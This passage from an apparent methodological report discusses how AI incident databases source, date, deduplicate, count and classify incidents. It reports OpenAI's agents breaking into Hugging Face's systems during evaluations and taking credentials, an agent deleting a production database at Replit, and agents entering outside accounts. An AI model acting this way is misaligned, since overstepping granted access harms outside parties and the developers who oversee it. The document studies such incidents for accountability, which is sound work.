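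AIID saves the full text of each source and the retrieval date. Editors can remove menus and adverts but must not reword the story, and if a page is hard to convert, they should also keep the original file. AIR keeps only short excerpts with a link. This avoids republishing other people's articles, but if the page disappears, readers will have the excerpts without the surrounding text.

A page that has changed since it was cited can be more misleading than a dead link. At the end of July, Hugging Face published a long technical account of the break-in. Forlini (2026), in *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets*, reported that the company then "quietly updated" it to make clear that the agent had got into software run by a customer of Modal, a cloud computing firm, and had not hacked Modal itself. Anyone who had cited the first version would now be pointing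 readers to different wording.

Software can find dead links quickly, but detecting that a page has been rewritten requires an earlier copy for comparison. A dated copy in a public web archive, such as the Internet Archive's Wayback Machine, is better than a database's own copy because the database's editors cannot alter it.

### The break-in at Hugging Face

The break-in by OpenAI's agents also shows why an entry may need several dates, each with its own source. Hugging Face later recovered a record of the agents' actions, and Schneier on Security's *More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face* (2026) reproduces the company's summary of those actions. OpenAI (2026) publicly named its models in a post on 21 July, and in August it published a technical report with a fuller chronology. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) covered that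 report and an outside review published the same day.

| Date in 2026 | What happened | Where the date comes from |
|---|---|---|
| 9 July | Earliest action that Hugging Face recovered | Hugging Face's account, in Schneier on Security |
| 11 July | Agents first ran their own commands on Hugging Face's systems | OpenAI, technical report |
| 13 July | Last action that Hugging Face recovered | Hugging Face's account, in Schneier on Security |
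| 16 July | Hugging Face disclosed the break-in | Hugging Face |
| 20 July | OpenAI found evidence that its agents may have been involved | OpenAI, technical report |
| 21 July | OpenAI announced that its models were responsible | OpenAI, public post |
| 26 August | OpenAI and outside reviewers published their investigations | Fortune |

Some accounts date the attack to 9–13 July, which includes everything the agents did on the way to Hugging Face. Others date it to 11–13 July, when the agents were inside its systems. Both ranges are defensible. Under AIID's order of dates, 11 July is the natural choice for an entry about harm to Hugging Face, with a note that related activity had begun by 9 July. An editor could reasonably choose 9 July if the entry also counts harm to the owner of an account the agents were using on another service from that date.

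Hugging Face's disclosure is the best early source for the break-in and for what the intruder reached, but it does not identify whose agents were involved. The company wrote that it did not know which model was behind them, or even whether it was a commercial model or one that anyone can download. An editor working that day should have left the developer's name blank. A guess that the attacker had downloaded a free model would have seemed sensible, but it would have been proved wrong within a week.

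OpenAI's post of 21 July settled who was responsible for the attack, since a company has little reason to admit falsely that it caused one. OpenAI's account of how it detected the activity needs more caution. According to the technical report, the first alert came on 19 July, three days after Hugging Face had gone public, and concerned other activity, which nobody at OpenAI then connected with the break-in. The post's statement that OpenAI's security team had discovered the anomalous activity internally could therefore mislead readers into thinking that OpenAI had caught its agents by itself.

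OpenAI and Hugging Face made the connection on 20 July. OpenAI's staff found Hugging Face credentials among files that the agents had stored, and contacted the company. Hugging Face replied that it had already replaced two of them during its own response. It had also found the name of an OpenAI server in its investigation. The companies had gathered their evidence separately, so the match corroborates the incident far more strongly than another ten articles about the disclosure would.

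METR and Redwood Research, two independent research organisations, wrote the 91-page outside review. It is the least self-interested of these sources, although OpenAI requested it and limited it to the events of 7 to 13 July. Willison's timeline, based on OpenAI's own talk, starts on 7 May. For most of the period between 7 May and 7 July, an editor has to rely on OpenAI's version.

Forlini's article shows how to handle an unpublished date. On 29 July, she listed the day OpenAI realised its models were responsible as unknown and cited a Reuters report that it was after 16 July. An entry written then should have recorded both details. After 26 August, an editor could fill in 20 July and cite the technical report.

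### Harms that the press and courts do not reach

Strict sourcing leaves out people whom journalists and courts do not reach. Suppose a welfare office's software wrongly stops a woman's payments. Her region has no local newspaper, she cannot afford a lawyer, and the office never admits the mistake. Her loss is real, but a database editor would have no source to cite for it.

According to AIID's guide, this skews the collection, so wealthy countries, well-known companies, spectacular events and English-language stories are likely to be overrepresented, while harm to marginalised groups, inside private organisations and through routine administration is likely to be underrepresented. AIR may have a similar bias, but nobody can measure it because the registry does not record an event's country or its source's language.

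The objection is right about the totals, because a low count for a country may only mean that few people there can get a harm reported in print. But this does not justify counting claims that compilers cannot support. Compilers could not tell the woman's claim from an invented one, and the total would depend on who submitted the most.

Compilers can keep such claims without counting them. A quarantined lead should have a label listing what is missing, such as a date, a victim or any document, so that someone can promote it when the evidence appears. Companies' own disclosures also produce such leads. In an update on 28 July, OpenAI said that its models had also got into a few accounts on outside services during other evaluations, but gave no names or dates. The company admits these events happened, but an editor could not write a separate entry for any of them.

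Quarantining claims is only a partial answer, because claims that nobody revisits are effectively discarded. The harder work is looking for evidence in local newspapers, regulators' notices and sources in languages other than English, as AIID's lead editor did for Kosovo. Publishing the number of quarantined claims next to the total, as Kumar and colleagues do, also helps readers see how much the rule excluded.

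### Correcting and withdrawing entries

Good sources sometimes turn out to be wrong or incomplete. *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English* argues that the two companies' later changes to their accounts were not a failure of public reporting, but would have been if made silently. A dated correction preserves what each company knew at the time, what changed and why. OpenAI's post meets that standard, with updates dated 28 and 29 July above the original text.

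Most updates to an entry in the AI Incident Database (AIID) add information, such as a new court ruling or the name of a developer that was unknown at first. Editors should rewrite the summary only if the new information changes the basic facts of the event, the harm or the AI's part in it. If they change which events the entry covers, they should say so in a note.

Later reporting sometimes undermines a whole entry. Atherton and McGregor's examples are a forensic report that turns out to be forged and a disputed finding that a video is a deepfake. Editors should then stop adding material or revise the entry to show the doubt, rather than keep a confident claim about AI just because an earlier article made it.

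If editors remove an entry, they should leave a record of it, because someone may already have cited it. When AIID's editors merge duplicate records, the retired number leads to the surviving record. A withdrawn entry could likewise keep its number and show the date and reason for its withdrawal, but be excluded from the count. This would be easy in AIR, because its numbers are permanent and its compilers never reassign them.

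The people who decide on corrections may have a stake in them. AIR's compilers work for a company that sells security products for AI agents, which stands to gain if agents look dangerous. Kumar and colleagues disclose this conflict and plan a correction process independent of the company, but it was not yet running when they froze their data in September 2026. Until it is, a vendor that disputes a record must complain to employees of a company in the same market.

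Corrections also spread more slowly than the original entries. AIID releases downloadable snapshots that don't change when its editors update the live site, and other projects build on its data. A researcher can therefore keep counting an event for months after the editors have withdrawn it. Anyone who publishes a figure from a copy of the data should give the snapshot's date and check the most important entries against the live database.

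## Deciding what counts as one incident

A compiler could record the July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face as one incident, or as two because the agents harmed both Hugging Face and the owner of an account they were using on another service. Counting each agent that took part would give about 700 incidents, and counting each action would give more than 17,600.

A database's counting unit is what it treats as one entry, such as an event, a campaign, a victim or an article. If compilers change the unit, their total changes even though no new incident has occurred. Atherton and McGregor warn that the number of incidents listed under a company can also change this way when AIID's editors merge two records for that company.

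### Same event, variant or new incident

AIID's editors first search the existing records for the people, systems, places and case names in a new source, then decide what to do next based on what they find.

| What the new source describes | What editors do | Adds an incident? |
|---|---|---|
| The same event as an existing incident | Attach the source as another report | No |
| A separate event with the same system, similar causes and similar harm | Consider treating it as a variant of the known incident | No |
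| An event that differs meaningfully in its actors, system, mechanism, setting or harm | Create a new incident and link it to related ones where useful | Yes |
| No qualifying event | File the source as an issue or leave it out | No |

Editors record later developments under the original incident. In the guide's example, a local reporter describes a robotaxi blocking an ambulance, and a regulator later investigates. Editors attach the regulator's notice to the existing incident, as they would a lawsuit, recall, fine or apology. Without this rule, one death could produce a new entry at each stage of a court case.

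One event is a variant of another only if both involve the same system and have similar causes and harms. If the system involved in one event is unknown, Atherton and McGregor recommend linking the two as related incidents, which keeps them separate in the count.

An incident total can be higher when sources disclose less. Suppose two lawyers file briefs containing precedents that a chatbot made up. If both admit using the same chatbot, editors could treat the second filing as a variant of the first, which would leave the total unchanged. If neither names the chatbot, editors would normally record two incidents. Editors can avoid this discrepancy by creating a new incident whenever a variant would hide distinct actors, places, official responses or historical significance, but the total then depends on which repeated events they think deserve their own incident number.

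### Campaigns and their parts

A coordinated campaign can count as one incident if the source describes it as a single bounded operation with the same actors, tools, targets and objective. Separate entries are usually better when sources independently document different victims, dates, countries or methods, and when people would want to look up those events separately.

AIID also allows an entry for a campaign and another for an event within it. Paeth and colleagues cite an entry on Russia's use of AI in disinformation campaigns meant to erode Western support for Ukraine, and another on a single deepfake of Olena Zelenska, the wife of Ukraine's president. The deepfake could have its own entry because there was enough reporting on it.

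The same article can support one entry for a particular deepfake and another for the campaign it was part of, and editors then link the two as related incidents. This helps someone looking for that deepfake, but anyone who adds up the entries will count it twice.

The guide therefore tells editors not to create smaller entries for every post, image, transaction or target merely to increase the number of records. AIID had 1,460 incidents in the first half of 2026, so a single campaign of 1,500 posts would more than double its total if each post had its own entry. Compilers trying to reach a target number of entries have a reason to ignore this limit. To test a smaller entry, editors can imagine deleting the campaign's entry. If the smaller one would then lack a date, victim or source of its own, it should not be separate.

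### Harms that repeat or have no clear edges

Some harms are hard to count under any rule. Paeth and colleagues, who reviewed AIID when it held just over 750 incidents, ask whether the Dutch childcare benefits scandal was one incident or one for each family. AIID has a single entry for it. This makes the common cause clear, but it also means that a scandal that led the Dutch government to resign counts the same as an offensive automatic translation that Facebook provided for a ceremony marking the King of Thailand's birthday.

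What counts as one incident can depend on how much detail the sources give. One AIID entry on Autopilot, Tesla's driver-assistance system, covers a US regulator's investigation that followed more than a dozen fatal accidents. Other entries describe single events, such as Autopilot mistaking the moon for a yellow traffic light. Paeth and colleagues explain that investigators and editors group similar crashes because reports often lack the technical details needed to tell them apart. The number of Autopilot entries is therefore a poor guide to the number of crashes, and an even worse guide to the number of deaths.

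Even a low error rate in a popular chatbot can affect thousands of people in much the same way. AIID's editors proposed "variants" in 2022 partly to deal with this repetition. No public database could list every occurrence, so most of those listed are ones that somebody reported on.

Other harms may be visible only across a large group. One AIID entry concerns a finding that YouTube recommended more election-fraud content to users who already doubted the election's legitimacy. It is unclear whether any individual viewer was harmed. Paeth and colleagues wrote that AIID takes a broad view and includes such cases. Under the narrower October 2026 guide, aggregate studies that do not identify particular events go on the list of issues. An editor who received the YouTube finding today might reasonably file it there. A yearly count that includes entries from both periods may therefore combine entries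 selected under different rules.

Journalists may combine several incidents into one article about a wider trend and leave out the dates and victims that database editors would need to separate them.

### How AIR reduced 602 candidates to 487 records

For the Agent Incident Registry (AIR), Kumar and colleagues searched 17 kinds of source, including other incident databases, security advisories, company disclosures, academic demonstrations and court records. These sources overlap, so the same event often turned up more than once. The search produced 602 candidate incidents.

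The team looked for pairs of records that shared an exact identifier, a source or a quotation, or that matched on vendor and date, and also compared titles. A curator reviewed every proposed match and merged 115 duplicates, leaving 487 records. The duplicates would have made AIR 24% larger without adding any events.

The files accompanying the paper list each merge decision and the record each candidate went into, so a reader who thinks the curator wrongly combined two events can separate them and recalculate the total. Some duplicates may remain, because two accounts of one event might not share any of the features used for matching. Kumar and colleagues also note that removing duplicates does not make a collection complete, since it provides no information about events that nobody disclosed or found.

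A record in AIR can represent an event, a campaign, a coordinated security advisory or a distinct vulnerability. If attackers later exploit a vulnerability that already has a record, the attack gets its own record only if it has a separate source and there is a separate question of whether it caused harm. Individual articles, victims and downloads never get their own records.

Counting each campaign once prevents a large one from dominating the registry, but it means that records vary greatly in scale. One record covers a research demonstration with more than 30,000 genuine downloads, another covers 11,908 working credentials, and a third covers the database that a coding agent deleted at Replit. Kumar and colleagues report that 38% of records involved realised harm, but this figure doesn't measure the share of people or companies affected.

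### How AIM turns articles into entries

The OECD's monitor, AIM, makes most of these decisions automatically. The OECD has used the following process since November 2024:

1. Event Registry, the news-monitoring platform, processes more than 150,000 articles a day and groups those about the same happening into an "event". AIM takes the events tagged with AI-related concepts, about 1,000 a day.
2. A small language model, GPT-4o mini, uses each event's summary to filter out those that seem irrelevant. A larger one, GPT-4o, then classifies the rest as incidents, hazards or unrelated events.
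3. The models classify each article separately, using its text. The event takes the most common label among its articles, and drops out if none of them describes an incident or hazard.
4. Another model, o3-mini, writes the title and summary and fills in details such as the type of harm and the country. It works from three articles by different outlets, which the OECD selects using the outlets' rankings in their own countries.
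5. Software compares the new summary with those already in AIM and retrieves the ten most similar. The o3-mini model then judges whether the new event belongs with any of them. If it does not, AIM gains an entry.

The process runs daily on events that are one to four days old and adds articles to an event for up to four days. The OECD chose this period to catch the peak of media coverage. It acknowledges that later articles are likely to be misclassified as a separate event.

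Four days is long enough for a story that fades quickly, but Mengesha and colleagues note that articles about an incident often appear months or even years later, as reporters move from the first news to analysis and trend stories. Stories about a death in March, a lawsuit in August and a settlement the following January could become three entries in AIM, whereas AIID's editors would attach all three to one incident.

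The comparison in the last step should catch some of these repeats. It could easily miss others, because a lawsuit summary may be mostly about the court and the company, with little about the death. The limit of ten may also exclude the right match when AIM already has dozens of entries on the same subject.

AIM used a different method before November 2024, which the OECD's *Event Registry data* describes. A trained classifier identified sentences that connected two named things, such as Tesla and Autopilot, with an AI incident. The definition of an incident was also broader, and included cases where an AI system did not perform as expected, even if no harm resulted. In testing, 89% of the items the classifier labelled as incidents were incidents. But incidents made up 72% of the test examples and are much rarer in ordinary news, so a larger share of its incident labels were probably wrong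 in use.

Until the OECD finishes relabelling the older entries, a chart covering 2023 to 2026 may combine two different measures, and a jump around the end of 2024 could come from the change of method.

### Seventy-seven entries and three cases

Mengesha and colleagues tested what both databases could show about chatbots and self-harm. They first wrote a "monitoring question", which specifies who is at risk, what exposes them to the harm, what counts as the harm and over what period. Theirs covers conversations in which US users seek support from a conversational AI system about suicidal thoughts or self-harm. They wanted to know in how many of these conversations in a calendar year the system encourages suicidal thoughts or self-harm, or fails to discourage them. They compared 2024 with 2025.

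AIM does not offer a bulk download, so the researchers collected its results in batches of up to 100. They limited the results to US events that involved chatbots or generated content and resulted in death, physical injury or psychological harm. Eight entries matched in 2024 and 77 in 2025.

Most of the matches concerned actual self-harm, lawsuits that followed it, or composite narratives. Composite narratives are articles that describe a pattern or combine several cases rather than report one event, such as an article about how chatbots tend to answer suicidal users. After the researchers removed these and the duplicates, AIM had one individual case for 2024 and three for 2025.

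Mengesha and colleagues do not say how many of the 74 surplus entries in 2025 were duplicates and how many were composites. They also give inconsistent accounts of how they found the matches, writing in one place that a language model analysed the AIM entries and in another that they used their language-model assessor only on AIID.

In AIID, the assessor found two matches for 2024, both individual suicides, and 12 for 2025. Six of the 12 were individual cases of suicide, self-harm or suicidal thoughts. Three were reports of safety tests in which chatbots gave harmful responses, and the other three were composite narratives.

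The assessor also estimated how many harms each entry represented, because one AIID entry can cover hundreds. The estimates for 2025 totaled between 10,014 and 110,025 harms, nearly all from two of the composite narratives. One drew on OpenAI's statement about how many of its users showed signs of suicidal thoughts, and the other on an assessment of chatbot personas that seemed designed to promote harms, including suicide.

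The unit in the monitoring question is a conversation in which a chatbot responded badly, but OpenAI's statement was about users in distress and the assessment was about chatbot personas. Adding such figures gives a large number with no clear meaning. The third composite, a warning from the American Psychological Association about chatbots on Character.AI, contributed little to the total.

The table shows how much the apparent increase depends on what is counted. The last row is a separate estimate, for which the researchers combined OpenAI's percentages for ChatGPT with its weekly user numbers, the share of those users in the US, and OpenAI's share of web traffic among AI platforms.

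| What is counted | 2024 | 2025 | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Matching entries in AIM | 8 | 77 | 9.6 times |
| Individual cases in AIM | 1 | 3 | 3 times |
| Matching entries in AIID | 2 | 12 | 6 times |
| Individual cases in AIID | 2 | 6 | 3 times |
| Estimated harms in AIID's matching entries | 2 | 10,014 to 110,025 | about 5,000 to 55,000 times |
| Estimated harmful conversations in the US | 2.4 million | 4 million | 1.7 times |

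AIM is several times larger than AIID, but it yielded only half as many individual cases for 2025. Its extra entries on this topic came from repetition and commentary, not wider coverage.

The study covers only one topic in one country and very few individual cases. Suicides linked to chatbots also attract lawsuits and much commentary, so they probably produce more repeated entries than a local voice-cloning scam would. The ratio of three distinct events to 77 entries therefore can't be assumed to hold across AIM. The study does show that a search of AIM can return mostly duplicates and composites, which users need to remove before counting incidents.

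### Why a total rises

In 2025, AIM gained an average of about 330 entries a month, according to Anti-Corruption Report's *From CEO Deepfakes to AI Slop, AI Incident Tracking Ramps Up*. Between May and November 2026, it gained roughly 22 a day, or about 670 a month. The pace has doubled if both figures count the same kinds of entry, but they may not.

That does not mean that AI is doing twice as much harm, or that it has become twice as dangerous to use. The number of entries is the product of four things:

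*entries = uses × harms per use × share of harms recorded × entries per recorded harm*

Mengesha and colleagues separate the first three. The fourth is the effect of the counting unit, including any duplicates. If any one of the four doubles while the others stay the same, the total doubles.

The self-harm study gives a rough idea of how the factors combine. The researchers estimate that relevant conversations tripled between 2024 and 2025 while the harm per conversation fell to about 0.56 of its earlier level, so harmful conversations rose 1.7-fold. Individual cases in AIM tripled, which suggests that the share of harms recorded rose about 1.8-fold. AIM entries per case rose 3.2-fold, from eight to about 26. Multiplying the four factors gives the 9.6-fold rise in entries.

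On these figures, more than half of that rise would disappear if AIM had kept the same number of entries per case. This is only an illustration, because it starts from a single case in 2024 and compares deaths and injuries with conversations. AIM also changed its method near the end of 2024, which may have contributed to the rise.

Mengesha and colleagues describe a series of filters between a harm and a database. Someone has to detect the harm, recognise that AI was involved, keep a record and pass it to somebody who reports it. The report then has to reach the database and fall within its scope. If half of all cases got through each of these six filters, only one in 64 would become an entry. If journalists took more interest and three quarters got through one of the filters instead of half, the number of entries would rise by 50% without any additional harm.

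Nobody has published figures for all four factors for AIM as a whole. But the OECD reports that incidents make up a falling share of AI news, which suggests that growing news coverage accounts for much of the increase in entries.

Mengesha and colleagues argue that comparisons over time are more reliable than the counts themselves, because a constant bias cancels out. If a database always recorded one harm in 50, its count would be far too low but its growth rate would be right. This is a good reason to keep a counting rule fixed, and to recalculate earlier years if it does change. But the argument fails when the bias changes, for example when a famous lawsuit leads reporters to look for similar cases.

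A measure of use is often missing too. The researchers tried the same approach on cyberattacks and deepfake scams but could not establish a trend for either. They could establish one for voice-cloning fraud only by using a weak measure of exposure, because nobody knows how many people the fraudsters tried to deceive. Atherton and McGregor advise against using AIID's counts to compare the safety of different systems without a defensible measure of exposure and a clear account of what the database misses.

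### Whether an inflated count is still a minimum

Mengesha and colleagues argue that even a database that counts some incidents more than once probably gives a reasonable lower bound for most kinds of harm, because so many AI harms go unreported.

A database's count is a safe minimum as long as the real harms it missed outnumber its surplus entries. In the self-harm study, AIM had 74 surplus entries for 2025, compared with an estimated 4 million harmful conversations. Even if that estimate were a thousand times too high, a count of 77 would still be a safe minimum.

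This argument is less convincing for harms that are nearly always recorded. Suppose driverless cars kill ten people in a year and a database covers nine of the deaths. Two duplicate entries would bring its count to 11, one more than the true number. Whether a count is a safe minimum also depends on which harm it is supposed to measure. Seventy-seven may be a safe minimum for harmful conversations, but it would be reckless to cite it as a minimum for suicides.

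The argument doesn't help with trends either. Even if 8 and 77 are both far below the true figures for their years, the increase between them would still greatly exaggerate the estimated growth in harm.

The reply is weakest for a padded database. Ordinary duplicates begin with a real event, and their number depends partly on how much coverage it received, whereas the compiler chooses how many padded entries to add. The total might still be lower than the true amount of harm, but readers could know that only from an independent estimate, and they would then learn nothing more from the padded count.

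Elsewhere in the paper, Mengesha and colleagues call incident databases a "hard lower bound", arguing that the true harm cannot be less than what has been recorded. That is true only if each record counted is a distinct event that really happened. A count of documented cases meets that condition if it excludes duplicates and composites and its sources are right, even if many other harms went unreported. For AIM's 2025 entries on chatbots and self-harm, the lower bound is three cases.

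## Building and testing a taxonomy on real incidents

Once compilers have decided what counts as one incident, they need categories for sorting incidents. They can start with ideas and look for matching cases, or start from the cases and identify common features. Either method can produce a grounded taxonomy, but someone still has to test it on incidents its creators had not seen.

### From concepts down and from cases up

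An author who works from concepts down deduces the categories from a theory or expert knowledge. She might reason that an AI system can do harm because of its data, its design or the way people use it, and then look for incidents of each kind. This approach is quick and can include dangers that nobody has reported yet. But she may never look for incidents, in which case the categories reflect only her assumptions.

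An author can build a taxonomy from cases by reading a sample of incidents, noting how they differ and grouping similar ones. Every category then contains at least one case. But the author can find only the kinds of incident that are in the sample, and a sample of news stories will mostly contain what reporters like to cover.

Software can also group incidents. *Examining the Nature and Dimensions of Artificial Intelligence Incidents* (2026) applied four automatic methods to 3,494 records from the OECD's incident monitor, AIM. The methods consistently produced six themes: autonomous vehicles, facial recognition, deepfakes, ChatGPT and other generative AI, social media platforms, and algorithmic bias. Agreement between the methods was 84–89% on autonomous vehicles and 66–68% on facial recognition. Because the methods depend on the wording of the records, most of these themes are news topics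 rather than kinds of failure. A face-matching program that misidentifies Black people more often than white people, for example, fits under both facial recognition and algorithmic bias.

Many authors follow neither route systematically. In *A method for taxonomy development and its application in information systems*, Nickerson, Varshney and Muntermann (2013) reviewed 73 papers that proposed new taxonomies in information systems, computer science and business. They classed 24, about a third, as intuitive, meaning that the authors had proposed whatever categories seemed sensible to them. The true number is uncertain because 30 of the papers did not identify a method and the reviewers had to infer one.

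### A method that alternates between the two

Nickerson and colleagues define a taxonomy as a set of dimensions, each with at least two characteristics that do not overlap and that together cover every case. Each object therefore has exactly one characteristic in each dimension. A taxonomy of AI incidents might have one dimension for the cause and another for the type of harm. Their method has five steps:

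1. Choose the general feature that the taxonomy is about, based on who will use it. Engineers who want to prevent a repeat may care about how systems fail, while a regulator may care about who suffers and how badly.
2. Decide in advance when to stop.
3. Choose a direction. Authors who have many cases but understand the subject poorly should start with cases, and those with the opposite problem should start with concepts. Authors who have neither should study the subject first.
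4. Complete one round. From cases, this means taking a sample, finding features that distinguish its members and grouping those features into dimensions. From concepts, it means proposing dimensions and then looking for real objects with each characteristic.
5. Check the stopping conditions and, if any of them fails, do another round in either direction.

They tried the method on mobile phone applications. The first round covered three applications (voice calls, messaging and television) and produced two dimensions: whether people use the application in real time, and whether information flows one way or both. They had to continue because this round had added new dimensions and more applications remained. The next round added five more applications, including navigation and advertising.

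Some of the stopping conditions are objective. The authors must have examined every object or a representative sample, the latest round must not have added, merged or split anything, and no category may duplicate another. Each characteristic must also have at least one object, so the authors must find an object for any empty characteristic or delete it. The remaining conditions require judgement, such as whether the taxonomy is concise, explains anything about its objects and can take new categories later.

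Outsiders can check the objective conditions only if researchers publish their sample and describe their rounds, and many do not. Eight years after the method appeared, *An Update for Taxonomy Designers* (Kundisch, Muntermann and colleagues, 2021) reviewed 160 papers that built taxonomies. Of these, 77% used the method, but only 63% made clear how many objects the researchers had examined, and only 48% made clear when they had decided to stop.

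Researchers have since used the method on AI. *Taxonomy of User Needs and Actions* (2025), which sorts what people ask chatbots to do, began with real conversations. Three researchers hand-coded a further random sample of 200 conversations before the team drew on concepts from earlier work.

### MAST, a taxonomy made from failed runs

MAST, the Multi-Agent System Failure Taxonomy, covers systems in which several language-model agents share a task. Researchers at the University of California, Berkeley, introduced it in *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?* They drew on seven popular software frameworks for building such systems and analyzed traces, which are complete records of what the agents wrote and did. They counted a run as a failure if the agents did not accomplish the task.

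Six expert annotators read the traces, each of which can run to more than 15,000 lines. They used grounded theory, a social science method in which researchers label what they notice as they read, compare the labels across cases throughout, and name the categories only afterwards. They derived 14 types of failure from 150 traces. *Coordination as an Architectural Layer for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) summarises the three groups these fall into: flaws in the system's design, such as unclear roles; breakdowns between agents; and inadequate checking of the result.

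Three annotators tested the categories by separately labelling 15 traces. Their agreement was 0.88 on Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance and has a maximum of 1. According to *multi agent systems fail like organizations*, a summary of the research, the team kept revising the taxonomy until agreement was this strong. The score therefore partly reflects how well the annotators had learned to apply definitions they had worked on. Fifteen traces is also a small sample for testing 14 categories.

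The same summary describes a harder test, in which the team used a language model to label the full set of more than 1,600 traces. Its labels agreed with human labels at a kappa of 0.77. On two further systems with new benchmarks, the kappa was 0.79, so the categories could also be applied consistently to material that had not been used to develop them.

Later work has extended MAST and exposed its limits. Cemri, Pan and colleagues (2025), from the original team, worked with IBM researchers to apply it to agents that handle IT operations. *Coordination as an Architectural Layer* points out that nobody can tell from a system's design alone which of the 14 failures it is most likely to have. *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users* (2026) notes that most research on such failures relies on controlled benchmarks. It studies 20,574 real sessions between developers and coding agents instead.

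MAST's reliance on benchmarks limits its use for incidents. Its cases really happened, but a failed benchmark run does not harm anybody outside the experiment. MAST therefore provides good evidence of how groups of agents fail, but very little about which failures hurt people.

In *A taxonomic system for failure cause analysis of open source AI incidents*, Pittaras and McGregor (2022) developed the Goals, Methods and Failures taxonomy from AIID incidents, without starting from a fixed list of labels. An annotator read the reports on an incident, marked the relevant passages, created or adjusted a label, linked it to those passages and wrote down the reasoning. The first version covered 41 incidents, 12.4% of the database at the time. Just over half of the labels were marked "potential" instead of "known" because news reports seldom explain why a system failed, but readers can check the passages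 linked to each label.

### What each category needs

A stranger should be able to apply a category without asking its author what it means. Each category therefore needs a definition, rules for what to include and exclude, at least one sourced case, and a near miss, meaning a case that almost fits the category but falls outside it. The table shows what this could look like for invented legal citations.

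| Part | Example |
|---|---|
| Definition | A court filing relies on a legal authority that an AI system made up |
| Inclusion rule | Include filings that the lawyer later corrects or withdraws |
| Exclusion rule | Exclude real cases that the filing misquotes, and false citations with no evidence of AI use |
| Sourced case | Sullivan & Cromwell's emergency bankruptcy motion |
| Near miss | A lawyer notices the invented citation in her draft and deletes it |

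Authors most often leave out the near miss, a case that almost fits a category, but annotators need it most because people seldom disagree about typical cases. *Repair or Resample?* (2026) found a weak boundary when three annotators separately sorted 536 failures of multi-agent systems into four categories. They agreed least on the category for repeated or stalled progress, which also accounted for 86 of the 123 category labels that the final review added. The researchers then wrote an explicit rule for when that category applies.

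Kumar and colleagues, who compiled the Agent Incident Registry (AIR), sort records by the ten risks that the Open Worldwide Application Security Project (OWASP) lists for AI agents. They set the minimum evidence for each label and distinguish it from neighbouring ones. For "tool misuse", the source must show an agent using a legitimate tool unsafely within its existing privileges. If the agent abused a credential or an inherited privilege, the record belongs under "identity and privilege abuse".

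### Trying the whole set on withheld incidents

Categories can pass these tests individually and still make a poor set. The best check is to withhold a random sample of incidents before anyone starts writing categories. When the taxonomy is finished, people who did not write it label the withheld incidents, and its writers report what share fit no category and what share fit several. Incidents the writers have already read cannot be used for this check, because the writers will have shaped the categories to fit them.

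Both figures are necessary because it is easy to improve either one while making the taxonomy less useful. A taxonomy whose only category was "harm involving AI" would leave nothing out and have no overlaps, but readers would learn nothing from it. A category called "other" can hide the same problem. In AIR, 113 of the 487 records (23%) are marked "other" for how the trouble began, so that part of the scheme fails to describe them.

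Few researchers who build AI taxonomies publish a test on withheld incidents, but some have applied an existing taxonomy to incidents that were not used to build it. *When AI Fails, What Works?* (2026) applied a taxonomy of mitigations, the steps organisations take in response to an AI failure, to real incidents. Of 23,994 labels, 9,629 (40%) required subcategories that the taxonomy did not have.

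AIR's records show the opposite problem with OWASP's list for agents. Only 36 of the 487 records (7%) fell outside it, mostly perception and planning failures in machines such as driverless cars. But of the 451 that fitted, 350 (78%) received more than one label. Multiple labels can be correct, since one attack can hijack an agent's goal, abuse a credential and run malicious code. But the labels add up to 964, so a pie chart of them would count most records at least twice. Kumar and colleagues use the labels to find cases, not to estimate how common each risk is.

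Labels can overlap harmlessly when they describe different aspects of an incident, such as its cause and the type of harm. This is why Nickerson and colleagues require a single characteristic per dimension, so an object can have several labels overall.

### Agreement between annotators

If two people read the same incident and choose different categories, a count for either category depends on who did the labelling. Raw agreement can be misleading, however, because annotators who mostly choose one popular category will often match by luck. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

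*kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)*

Suppose two annotators sort 100 incidents into two categories and agree on 80 of them. Each puts 80% of the incidents in one category and 20% in the other. By chance alone, they would both choose the larger category 0.8 × 0.8 = 64% of the time and the smaller one 0.2 × 0.2 = 4% of the time, so chance agreement is 0.68. Kappa is (0.80 − 0.68) / (1 − 0.68) = 0.375. Despite agreeing on 80% of the incidents, the annotators achieved only a little more than a third of the possible improvement over chance.

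If each had instead used the two categories equally often, chance agreement would have been 0.5 and the same 80 matches would have given a kappa of 0.6. A kappa is therefore hard to interpret without the raw agreement and the size of each category. It is also imprecise when the sample is small. *Evaluation Blindness* (2026) reports a kappa of 1.00 for a six-class taxonomy, after its author and one engineer at Meta agreed on all 20 incidents they labelled. That result is still compatible with a long-run disagreement rate of one incident in seven.

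The table compares this result with others. It includes *Unmitigated?* (2026), in which people judged whether passages in company documents acknowledged any AI risk.

| Study | What people labelled | Kappa |
|---|---|---|
| *Evaluation Blindness* | 20 AI incidents | 1.00 |
| *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?* | 15 traces | 0.88 |
| *Unmitigated?* | Passages from company documents, any risk or none | 0.43 to 0.72 |
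| *Repair or Resample?* | 536 failures, exact set of categories | 0.57 |
| *Repair or Resample?* | The same failures, weakest category only | 0.37 |

The two highest figures come from the two smallest samples, and people who had developed the taxonomy took part in both cases. The 536 failures give a more realistic idea of what to expect. All three annotators chose exactly the same categories for 280 of them (52%).

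### Labels from language models

People label slowly, so compilers increasingly use language models instead. These models do well on broad yes-or-no questions. *RiskNet* (2026) used one to identify reports of AI risk incidents and checked its choices against human labels on 2,000 articles. About 96% of the articles it picked were incident reports according to the human labels, and it found 97% of the reports that people had labeled as such. In *Unmitigated?*, a language model agreed with human reviewers on whether a passage mentioned a risk (kappa of 0.64 to 0.88) more closely than the reviewers agreed with one another.

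Models are much less reliable when they have to choose among fine categories. *The AI Risk Observatory* (2026) had a model label passages from companies' annual reports and compared its labels with reference labels. It measured overlap as the number of labels in both sets divided by the number in either set. The average was 0.73 for broad types of statement but 0.33 for ten categories of risk. Two annotators would score 0.33 if each assigned two labels and only one matched. *Understanding Communication Failures in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026) also found that models could sometimes recognise broad kinds of failure but struggled to attribute an error to a particular turn in a conversation.

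In the same annual reports, the model tagged 40 of the checked passages as describing actual harm, but none of the checked passages did. A taxonomist who relied on the model would have counted 40 cases in an empty category, so a person should read at least the cases that justify having a category.

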